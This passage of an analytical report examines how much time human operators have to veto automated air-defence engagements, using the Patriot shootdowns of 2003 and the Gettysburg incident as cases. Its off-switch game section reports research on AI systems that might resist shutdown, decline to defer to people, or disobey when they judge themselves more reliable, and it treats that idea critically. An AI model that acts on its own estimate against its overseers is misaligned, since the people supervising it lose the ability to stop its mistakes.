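Earlier detection gives the crew more time. If the ship in the illustration detected the fast missile at 48 km instead of 24, it would have 50 seconds, just enough for the 45-second sequence. But doubling the range is hard. Boord and Hoffman explain that a radar must stand four times as high to double its horizon against low-flying missiles, and the height of a ship's mast is limited. Against a missile above the horizon, doubling the range takes 16 times the radar power. An aircraft or another ship can detect the missile sooner and pass on its position, but the crew then depends on a data link.

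Faster identification can achieve as much without new radar. Suppose sensing and noticing an error take 30 of the 45 seconds, deciding takes 10, and the remaining steps take 5. Cutting the first 30 seconds to 5 would reduce the total to 20, which fits the window for the fast missile. Making the switch work twice as fast would save a second or two. Crews can also do some of the work beforehand. Defense One (2025) reports that in the hours before a Houthi attack, the destroyer Stockdale used threat data at least three times to adjust its radar and tactics.

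A limit on area can guarantee some time for supervision. If the crew bars automatic fire at anything beyond 12 km, the slower missile takes 40 seconds to come within the limit and the faster one about 13. But the ship then has less time for a second shot if the first one misses.

A limit on duration reduces the number of chances for error, though it gives operators no more time to stop any one engagement. If friendly aircraft pass at a steady rate, a weapon left in automatic mode for half an hour will meet about a twelfth as many as one left on for six hours. SIPRI (2020) warns that autonomy puts more distance "in time, space and understanding" between a decision to use force and its consequences. Limits on area and duration reduce the distance in time and space, but a commander can set both and still misunderstand how the weapon selects its targets.

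Lawmakers could also set a minimum time for the decision. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that Congress require a five-second window for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defence. Five seconds might be enough for someone who has already noticed a problem, but it is far too short for someone who still has to find it. The exclusion is understandable, since a missile travelling at 900 metres per second covers 4.5 km in five seconds, but it means the rule would not apply when supervisors have the least time.

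Waiting also lets information go out of date. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) simulated a swarm of aerial and ground drones. The software took about 11 seconds to turn a first observation into a possible target and 12 to turn it into a mission. The paper found that the lifetime of a threat report limits the time for human deliberation. A longer lifetime gives people more time to think but raises the risk that they approve an attack on a place the target has left. The paper recommends setting the lifetime based on how long people are expected to take as well as how often the sensors report.

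### The window after launch

After launch, the time available to stop a munition is its remaining flight time minus the radio link delay and the time the munition needs to respond. In Boord and Hoffman's example, a ship detects a missile at 56 km and launches an interceptor 10 seconds later. If both fly at the speed of sound (Mach 1), they meet 76 seconds after launch. If the incoming missile flies at Mach 3 instead, they meet after 33 seconds, which is too soon to complete a 45-second stopping sequence.

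A faster interceptor shortens this window. One that flies at Mach 3 meets the Mach 1 missile after 38 seconds, half the previous time, and 39 km from the ship instead of 26. A crew willing to destroy the missile at 26 km could therefore wait about 50 seconds longer before firing. Having more time before firing and less in flight would help supervision, because crews can abort only some interceptors after launch. However, crews may prefer to use the extra time for a second shot.

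Loitering munitions fly much more slowly. AeroVironment (2025), an American manufacturer, says its Switchblade 400 takes eight minutes to reach a target 20 km away. A delay of, say, two seconds for the video to reach the operator and the order to reach the munition hardly matters over that time, but the mistake may come late in the flight. If the munition picks out the wrong vehicle from 1 km away and dives at 40 metres per second, roughly its listed dash speed, it will hit in 25 seconds. If the link takes two of those seconds and pulling away takes three, the operator has 20 seconds to notice the mistake, decide and give the order.

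### When a veto reduces harm

A veto prevents harm when the operator stops a mistaken engagement and causes harm when the operator stops a correct one. On average, each engagement under supervision gains:

value of the veto = p·s·H − (1 − p)·f·L

Here p is the chance that an engagement is mistaken, s is the chance that the operator stops a mistaken one, and f is the chance that the operator stops a correct one. H is the harm from a mistaken engagement, and L is the harm from stopping a correct one, allowing for the chance that another weapon deals with the threat.

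As an illustration, if 1% of engagements are mistaken (p = 0.01) and the operator stops half of those (s = 0.5) and 2% of the correct ones (f = 0.02), then out of 10,000 engagements the operator stops 50 mistaken ones and 198 correct ones. The veto therefore reduces harm only if the harm from a mistaken engagement (H) is more than about four times the harm from stopping a correct one (L). It would not reduce harm if the mistake would kill two airmen and the missile might sink a ship with 300 people aboard. H would easily exceed the threshold if the mistake would destroy an airliner and the threat is a small drone that the ship's guns can handle anyway.

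The answer also depends on how many real threats there are. Suppose a weapon wrongly engages one in every 1,000 friendly aircraft that pass, and correctly engages every hostile missile. In a month with 1,000 friendly flights it makes one mistake on average, but that one mistake may be a small or a large share of its engagements:

| Hostile missiles in the month | Share of engagements that are mistaken (p) | The veto helps if H is more than |
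|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.1% | 40 times L |
| 99 | 1% | 4 times L |
| 11 | 8% | 0.44 times L |
| 1 | 50% | 0.04 times L |

The figure of 11 is close to a real rate, since Defense One reports 170 Houthi attacks on US Navy warships in 15 months, although one attack can involve several missiles. The other figures are illustrative. Every row assumes the same performance from the weapon and the operator. Human supervision helps most when there are many friendly aircraft and few missiles in the sky, and least during a heavy attack, so crews have reason to change modes as the threat changes.

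A heavy attack also affects s because it gives operators less time. If the stopping sequence takes longer than the window, the veto stops nothing, so s and f are both zero. If the operator must instead approve each shot and has no time to respond, the weapon does not fire, so s and f are both one. With p at 0.01, requiring approval in that case reduces harm only if H is more than 99 times L.

The formula is a simple case of a method in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000), which compares people with machines at detecting failures. The comparison requires each one's rates of misses and false alarms, how much good or harm each right or wrong decision does, and the prior chance of a failure. By this method, a machine can be the better choice even if it catches fewer mistakes than a person. Suppose an automatic check stops only 30% of mistaken engagements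 but just 0.1% of correct ones. With p still at 0.01, the check reduces harm when H is more than a third of L, and it does better than the human operator until H is more than nine times L. The two can also work together if the machine catches mistakes that the operator would miss.

### The off-switch game

Research on AI systems that might resist shutdown includes a similar calculation. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to benefit a person but is unsure what the person wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action's value to the person may be positive or negative, and switching off has a value of zero.

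A person who never errs will allow the action exactly when its value is positive. If the robot waits, it gets every possible gain and avoids every possible loss, so it can never expect to do better by acting at once. Waiting is strictly better whenever the action might turn out either good or bad, even if the robot is highly confident that the action is good.

The result changes when the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is then:

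Δ = σ² × (responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance of correction)

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as the action's value rises. The chance of correction is the chance that the person overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if corrections came at random. Waiting is therefore better when the robot is uncertain and the person judges well, but not when the robot is fairly sure and the person's choices are close to random. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

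Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed any distribution of values and let the person's reliability differ between good and bad actions. Subtracting the expected value of acting from that of deferring in their model gives the veto formula above. They also note that people may decide badly because they cannot process data fast enough, a familiar problem in air defence.

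*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example of how reliable a person's answers must be for an AI to benefit from asking. An AI assistant is 90% sure its user would like an expensive hotel. Booking it gains 45 units on average if the user likes it and loses 5 on average if not. If the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. The threshold is low because the user probably wants the hotel and a needless refusal loses nine times as much as an unwanted booking.

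The balance of harms may be quite different for weapons. If H equals L and the operator errs equally often in both directions, the veto helps only if the operator errs less often than the weapon. If the weapon is wrong once in 100 engagements, the operator must be right more than 99% of the time. If H is ten times L, the operator of the same weapon can be wrong up to about 9% of the time. Experiments show how well operators perform, but a single accuracy figure is not enough to decide whether they should have a veto.

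The off-switch game only partly resembles the weapons problem, because with today's air defences the commander chooses whether the system defers to an operator by selecting a mode. Neth worries that a future AI system might make this choice itself and decide not to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Milli and colleagues, who found that a robot with a good model of an imperfect person can serve that person better by sometimes disobeying. That argument is troubling for weapons because it relies on the machine's own estimate of its reliability, which may be wrong in exactly the cases where someone needs to stop it.

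### Replies that change the assumptions

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant about the action. In air defence, neither the operator nor the weapon has all the relevant information. The radar measures the track, while the operator may know from a radio call that a friendly jet is coming home. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies such cases. In one example, a user can see which version of an operating system a computer has, and an AI assistant can see which version some file-deleting code suits. Running code on the wrong version does little damage with one kind of code and crashes the computer with the other. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks first, and 1.75 if it runs the less dangerous code at once and asks only about the other.

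This suggests that supervisors should concentrate on the engagements in which a mistake would do the most damage. But Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can make it optimal for the machine to hand over fewer decisions. Better displays may still be worth having, since more information never lowers the best achievable payoff in their model.

A machine may also have evidence of danger that its supervisor lacks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that detects a broken shelf bracket its supervisor cannot see. Lifting the load would lose 840 units on average, whereas it would gain 430 if the shelf were sound. The supervisor puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so the lift looks worth 49 units on average and she would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. The robot therefore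 has no reason to ask, and the load falls. If both understood a request as a warning of real danger, she would stop the lift. An operator learns nothing from a weapon's request for confirmation if it makes one for every target, but could learn from a rare alert about contradictory data that a particular track needs a second look.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, point out that the original game lasts one round and has no penalty for asking. In air defence, waiting for an answer uses up the available time, so a fuller veto formula would subtract a penalty for delay. With many rounds, a robot may ignore an order to switch off because it could still do something useful later. Freedman and Gleave fixed this by adding a "wait" response, which, like disengagement, rejects one action without shutting the robot down.

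All these results assume that designers have built the machine's beliefs and goals correctly. *New paper*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a reply in which Ryan Carey looks for guarantees under weaker assumptions, such as that one small verified module works. For a weapon, that module could be a separate circuit that cuts power to the launcher whatever the targeting software computes. Engineers can test such a circuit far more thoroughly than an AI model's judgement, but someone still has to send the order.

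### Correlated errors and saturation attacks

The veto formula works only if s describes the operator's performance on the weapon's actual mistakes. A figure from routine training may be too high, because the operator and the weapon often rely on the same data. On Gettysburg, a failed identification system could mislead both the software and the sailors. If s falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when both have the same false information, H must be about 20 times L, instead of four times, before the veto helps. A second source of information that fails independently may raise s more than a second person at the same screen.

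Mistakes also tend to come in groups, as they did on Gettysburg. If one confirmed mistake raises the chance that the next engagement is also mistaken from 1% to 50%, the veto becomes worthwhile even when H is a small fraction of L. So a crew can be right to let its weapon fire automatically and have good reason to override it a minute later. The average value of p over a whole deployment does not show this change.

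The formula also puts H and L on a single scale, so a large enough military benefit can outweigh any number of civilian deaths. But Article 57 requires cancelling an attack on a target that proves not to be military, even if cancelling would leave a real threat elsewhere.

In a saturation attack, several missiles arrive together so that the defence cannot deal with them all. Boord and Hoffman describe missiles that follow one another along the same path, and missiles that arrive at the same moment from different directions, which they consider the worst case for timing. Jammers can add false targets that appear to follow a real missile. The simple window applies to each contact separately, but one operator has to divide the same seconds among all of them. If checking a contact takes 15 seconds, an operator with a 70-second window can check four. If there are eight contacts, half go unchecked.

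Giving the operator a larger share of the decisions would not help here. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to apply limited human oversight. In a saturation attack, that could mean letting the weapon engage contacts that fly like missiles and reserving the operator's attention for those that might be aircraft. An enemy who learned this rule could fly missiles along friendly aircraft routes to draw the operator's attention or delay the shot.

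## Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft

Accident investigators can establish the order of events, what each person knew and which conditions made a mistake more likely. But they start from a wreck, so they can't supply a figure that the veto formula needs, which is how often operators stop mistaken engagements. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War but gives no count of them. (John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.)

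Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against missiles aimed at its radar. It had no assigned role against aircraft in that war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary. Each crew believed it was dealing with a missile.

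### The Tornado that looked like a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, Kuwaiti time, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second jet had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it and instantly killed both airmen on board. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

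The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's emissions. The track was coming straight at the battery. The crew queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so the crew fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

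Several safeguards could have revealed the mistake, but each failed for a different reason. Patriot's computer recognises hostile missiles partly by how they fly. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available around the world, so they were broad enough that a jet descending to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower, to match the known threat from Iraq.

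The Tornado's IFF set had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit instruments gave no warning of it. Ground crew had checked the set before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The battery could send queries in the encrypted Mode 4, but its crew had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though having them would not have helped if a power failure had disabled every mode.

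The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The planners who wrote the procedures for returning to the base had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and nothing on its screen showed that the symbol was wrong. The board also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's flight path was changing. A pause might therefore have saved the aircraft even if nobody had noticed the mistake. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and included little on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms. Waiting would have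 been dangerous if the missile had been real, since it would have been heading for the crew's own radar. But a crew that knew more about what Iraq could fire might have waited longer before firing.

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, also investigated. It attributed the misidentification to a failure of the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story. The British board treated the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned how the Americans had set up and used Patriot.

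The head of RAF Strike Command asked that every British aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. Both changes help people discover a fault minutes or hours before a battery's crew has to decide whether to fire.

### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered Patriot units to put their launchers on standby. Hawley explains that the system could then stay in automatic engagement mode, but it would not fire a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready. The commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system fired.

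The second shootdown happened under this arrangement on 2 April, when Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, was flying an F/A-18C back from a mission over Iraq. In his last e-mail home, according to UPI (2003), he had listed avoiding Patriot missiles among his top concerns and described the chaos of flying into a war zone where more than 1,000 aircraft were in the air every day.

The Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The Army later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, the officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but he either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first launcher to become ready fired a PAC-3, one of the newer Patriot missiles with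 their own seeker. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker picked up White's jet instead.

The details about standby come from Hawley, who led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns. CENTCOM's public summary of its investigation is much less detailed but is consistent with his account. Two Patriot batteries told a command centre that they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile, and its staff relied on those reports, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Soldiers also violated standard launch procedures, according to the summary, which does not specify the procedures or explain the misidentification.

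Hawley maintains that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both statements could be true if training had drifted from the written procedures, but the public summary gives too little detail to settle the matter. CENTCOM took more than 20 months to release the summary, according to December 2004 press reports reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Ten months earlier, Riggs (2004) had asked in *Blue On Blue*, a Texas television station's investigation, whether chronic faults in the newly upgraded system contributed to White's death.

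*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that false tracks of this kind appeared when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft. If so, the reports from the two batteries had a common cause, and the second added almost no evidence to the first, although it must have looked like confirmation.

Standby worked in that it kept the launchers from firing until a person changed their state. The accident happened when people returned the weapon to ready. Because automatic mode was still on, this amounted to approving a shot, but the order sounded like one to prepare. The arrangement had turned a weapon that operators could veto into one that needed a human act before it fired, and the person performing that act did not realise what it would do.

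Designers could prevent this by having the battery switch automatically to semi-automatic mode when a launcher returns to ready, so that the first shot would need a separate order. The console could also warn that a target is waiting and that the launcher will fire at once. Either remedy would slightly delay the response to a real ballistic missile, which is presumably why commanders left the automatic mode on. Directive 3000.09 now calls for clear procedures to activate functions as well as to deactivate them. Testing only whether standby prevented firing would not have revealed the problem with the April 2003 arrangement.

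The crew could also, in principle, have aborted the engagement after launch. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not done so, despite having what it judged to be enough evidence. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged an F/A-18, and if it didn't know, it had no reason to abort.

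### How often Patriot engaged the wrong target

Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf after the battery's radar locked on to the jet, according to AP's *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. No Americans were hurt. The pilot fired an AGM-88, an anti-radiation missile of the general kind that the other crew thought it had seen over Kuwait. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot fired because he or she believed the battery was an enemy one. The battery had not launched anything, so the case shows a failure of identification but not whether the battery's crew would have held fire.

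Sources give different numbers of engagements in the war, mostly because they count different things. The Defense Science Board counts nine, all against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Hawley adds the two against friendly aircraft, for a total of 11. Ding counts 12, including three friendly-fire incidents, and appears to include the F-16 case. The total of 11 is the most useful for judging when the weapon fired wrongly, and two of those engagements, or 18%, were mistakes.

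The same two mistakes look rare when compared with the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, so Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one. It estimates that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen.

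Under these conditions a veto is very valuable, at least if operators can use it well. If 18% of engagements are mistaken and the operator performs like the one in the earlier illustration, the veto reduces harm whenever a mistaken engagement does more than about a fifth as much harm as stopping a correct one. The 18% is very uncertain because it comes from only 11 engagements, and the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 50%. It also excludes any mistaken engagements that operators stopped, because nobody counted those.

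The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine attempted intercepts succeeded and the ninth probably did, and no Iraqi ballistic missile that Patriot engaged caused damage or loss of life. A stricter rule on firing would have put some of this protection at risk.

The board identified three shortfalls related to the friendly-fire incidents. First, Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Second, Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft did not share a common picture of the sky, which left a battery "very much alone". Third, the Army operated Patriot largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. This suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq a few missiles flew among thousands of friendly aircraft. The board called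 for more operator involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. Its full report is classified, and according to the public summary, there was often too little data to determine exact causes.

### Hawley on crews that cannot supervise

Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions made decades earlier. Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system that briefly defended against nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, where a computer could safely take over most of the battle. Patriot works in lower, more cluttered airspace, where tracks are easier to confuse. Hawley mainly objects that Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement already under way.

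When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles too fast for people to handle each step. The Army left the Gulf War confident in the automatic mode, then reduced its Patriot crews' training and experience levels. Hawley set out the likely problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the 2003 shootdowns, he recalls, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. Hawley is the only source for this conversation, but because he wrote the warning in 1992, it is harder to dismiss as hindsight than most explanations of accidents.

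Hawley calls a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew a "de facto fully automated system". The operators may have a button that stops an engagement, but they cannot judge when the computer is wrong, so they let it proceed. In the veto formula, their chance of stopping a mistake is close to zero. For two decades, he writes, American rules had required "positive human control" of such weapons without defining it, and officials were satisfied if a "warm body" sat at the console. The same objection applies to the current directive, under which a working veto can exempt a defensive weapon from senior review.

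Better training might not be enough. An Army general, Michael Vane, described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at this kind of work, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He is no longer sure what training would be adequate. Yet he does not want the automatic mode removed, because a large missile attack could overwhelm people approving each shot, and a crew that trusts the computer too little can also fail. He would use difficult cases to teach crews when to trust the system.

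### Ding on software that sets operators up to fail

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, looks for causes in how weapons are developed, before a crew operates them. Under the waterfall model, a contractor sets a system's requirements at the start, builds it, and lets its users try it near the end, when changing the design has become too expensive. Ding argues that weapons developed this way reach their operators with confusing displays, undiscovered faults, and known faults that are too expensive to fix.

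Operational tests had shown before the war that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected this fault or covered it in operators' training. In 1991 a timing error in the software stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists had already written a fix but gave it low priority, because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. After 2003 the Army Research Laboratory began its own study of operators' vigilance, and ended by warning against putting too much blame on them.

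Ding also explains why official inquiries seldom reach such conclusions. Their members are typically military operators, who prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials. He counts more than 70 references to the captain in the Pentagon's report on the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The report never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Inquiries that examine only the last few minutes before a shootdown tend to attribute it to events in those minutes. The British board did better, since it criticised the criteria in Patriot's computer, though not the process that produced them.

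Hawley and Ding disagree less than their different emphases suggest. Hawley is one of Ding's main sources on Patriot, and he too complains that the Pentagon tests weapons with real users only when it is too late to redesign them. They disagree about how much a better crew could have achieved. Ding thinks that even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk substantially, because the IFF problems left them too little time and information to overrule the computer. The British finding about the Tornado counts against this, because a crew that knew how false alarms behave could have waited some seconds and would probably have seen the symbol change.

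Several causes of the Tornado's loss, including the missing communications equipment, the route back to the base and the undetected fault in the British aircraft, also had little to do with how Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, wrote software. The F/A-18's loss is a mixed case. Ding accepts that developers would have struggled to discover the false tracks in advance. But trials with real battalion staff might well have revealed that they would order launchers to ready without expecting them to fire.

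Ding's wider evidence is three accidents and one success, all American. The success is a flight-planning tool that programmers repaired within 12 hours, with help from its users, during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Such a tool is very different from a weapon that has to work correctly the first time. The four cases make it plausible that early contact with operators prevents accidents, but they can't show how large the effect is.

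### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

The US Army and Navy operate weapons with similar automatic functions in different ways, so comparing them is a rough test of whether crew practice matters. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes this comparison. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it.

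| | Army practice with Patriot, around 2003 | Navy practice with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| General approach | Automatic engagement by default | A preference for decisions by people |
| Identifying a track | Crews learned to trust the computer's classification | Several sailors take part, and can do it by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Rote drills | Warnings that parts of the system, such as IFF, may be faulty |
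| Automatic functions | One setting for identification and one for engagement | Separate settings for IFF queries, identification, removing false tracks, proposing targets and firing |

The separate settings on Aegis partly address Hawley's complaint about Patriot, since a crew can automate the tedious steps and still decide for itself whether to fire. A 1991 Navy training manual tells sailors that a missing IFF reply may mean faulty equipment and that they should send aircraft to look at the contact. But if time is short, they must assume it is an enemy. A Navy crew following this advice with only a minute to decide could well have fired on the Tornado too.

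The Navy's approach did not prevent the Vincennes disaster, which killed all 290 people on the airliner. Kahn and colleagues conclude that Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending and took it for a military jet. The Patriot crews, by contrast, had accepted false information from a machine. Giving people more control reduces the risk that they will accept a machine's errors, but may increase the risk that they will act against correct information.

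The comparison can't establish whether the Navy's practice is safer, because it includes no rates, such as mistakes per hour of operation or per engagement, and the missions differed. Patriot crews in Iraq were guarding against ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion than most aircraft do. But the contrast does suggest that a rule about a weapon's design covers only part of the problem, since two services can give people very different roles in similar systems.

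Hawley blames both shootdowns on reliance on the automatic mode, but Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. The Ministry of Defence does not name the mode in the Tornado case, but it says the crew decided to engage and launched the missile, which fits semi-automatic mode. Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown makes sense only if Patriot was in automatic mode. If both descriptions are right, the Tornado was shot down even though a person had to approve each shot, and the F/A-18 was shot down despite a general hold on the launchers.

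### What the Army changed

The fastest change came from the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations. After the F/A-18 was lost, it withdrew permission for Patriot units to fire on their own authority, even in self-defence. From then on they needed specific approval for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of combat. No Patriot fired again during the invasion. The rule prevented further mistakes without visible harm, but Iraq happened to launch no more ballistic missiles that Patriot would have had to stop, so the invasion gives little evidence of how the rule would work under attack. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

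Over the following years the Army added more oversight of engagement decisions. It put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators how to query the system about its classification of a track. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that Patriot can be wrong. According to Ding, Patriot also received new software and adjusted displays.

These measures address the causes that investigators found, but they appear to have worked only in part. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient. He also reported that crews testing new Patriot software in operational tests kept making the kinds of mistakes seen in Iraq, particularly when a test departed from its script. He gives no figures, so it is unclear whether these mistakes became rarer.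 A published count of mistaken engagements in such tests, including those that operators stopped, would be more informative than another accident report.

### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) reports that Kuwait at first said publicly only that several US warplanes had crashed. CENTCOM then announced that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

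Early rumours blamed a Patriot battery because Kuwait has them, but the evidence soon pointed to a piloted fighter. According to Air Data News, the Wall Street Journal and Air & Space Forces Magazine cited people briefed on the initial findings and reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, examined a video that shows the F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. The damage at the F-15E's rear suggests a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. A former F/A-18 pilot told him that such a missile launches when the pilot presses the trigger, and that an accidental launch could explain one loss but not three.

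Neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait had publicly confirmed which weapon was used when Air Data News reviewed the case. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still attributes the losses to friendly fire without naming a weapon. But a crewed fighter is by far the best-supported explanation. If a pilot chose the targets and fired each missile, the case is not evidence for or against automated weapons.

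The same caution applies to an American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. In a preliminary assessment, CENTCOM attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The pilot survived. CENTCOM has not yet explained how the other aircraft came to target the jet.

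## Ship defences and automatic guns that fired wrongly or stayed silent

When the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets in December 2024, the people around it had more information than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Navy investigators found that sailors across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The Navy released the 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025 with reports on three other accidents from the same deployment. It is the most heavily redacted of the four, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*.

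### How Gettysburg lost track of friendly jets

Gettysburg was running air defence for a group of ships it had operated with on only seven of the 45 days before the incident, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). An earlier joint exercise had shrunk from ten days to two because the Navy was short of refuelling ships. The cruiser took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would come back.

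According to The War Zone, sailors told the investigators that the ship's faulty identification (IFF) display sometimes showed stale information. At other times it left out replies in Mode 5, the encrypted successor to the Mode 4 that had worked so poorly for Patriot, or did not match replies to the tracks in the network ships use to pool their radar data. Intermittent faults like these are in some ways worse than a dead screen, because a crew can see that a dead screen has failed and look elsewhere.

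The Link 16 data network failed for about three hours that evening and came back more than two hours before the first shot. But the investigators' list of the ship's deficiencies also included a fault with the position reports that jets send over the network, so the restored link may not have shown the crew where every jet was.

As the jets flew home, the watch was changing over in the ship's combat information centre, from which the crew fights, and the incoming sailors did not know about the IFF fault. Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored full coverage only shortly before the engagements. The radar on the E-2D Hawkeye, an aircraft that watches the sky for the whole group, was also malfunctioning. According to *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable accidents* (2025) by WHRO, the public broadcaster in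 the strike group's home port of Norfolk, Virginia, some of the cruiser's sailors had been on watch for more than nine hours.

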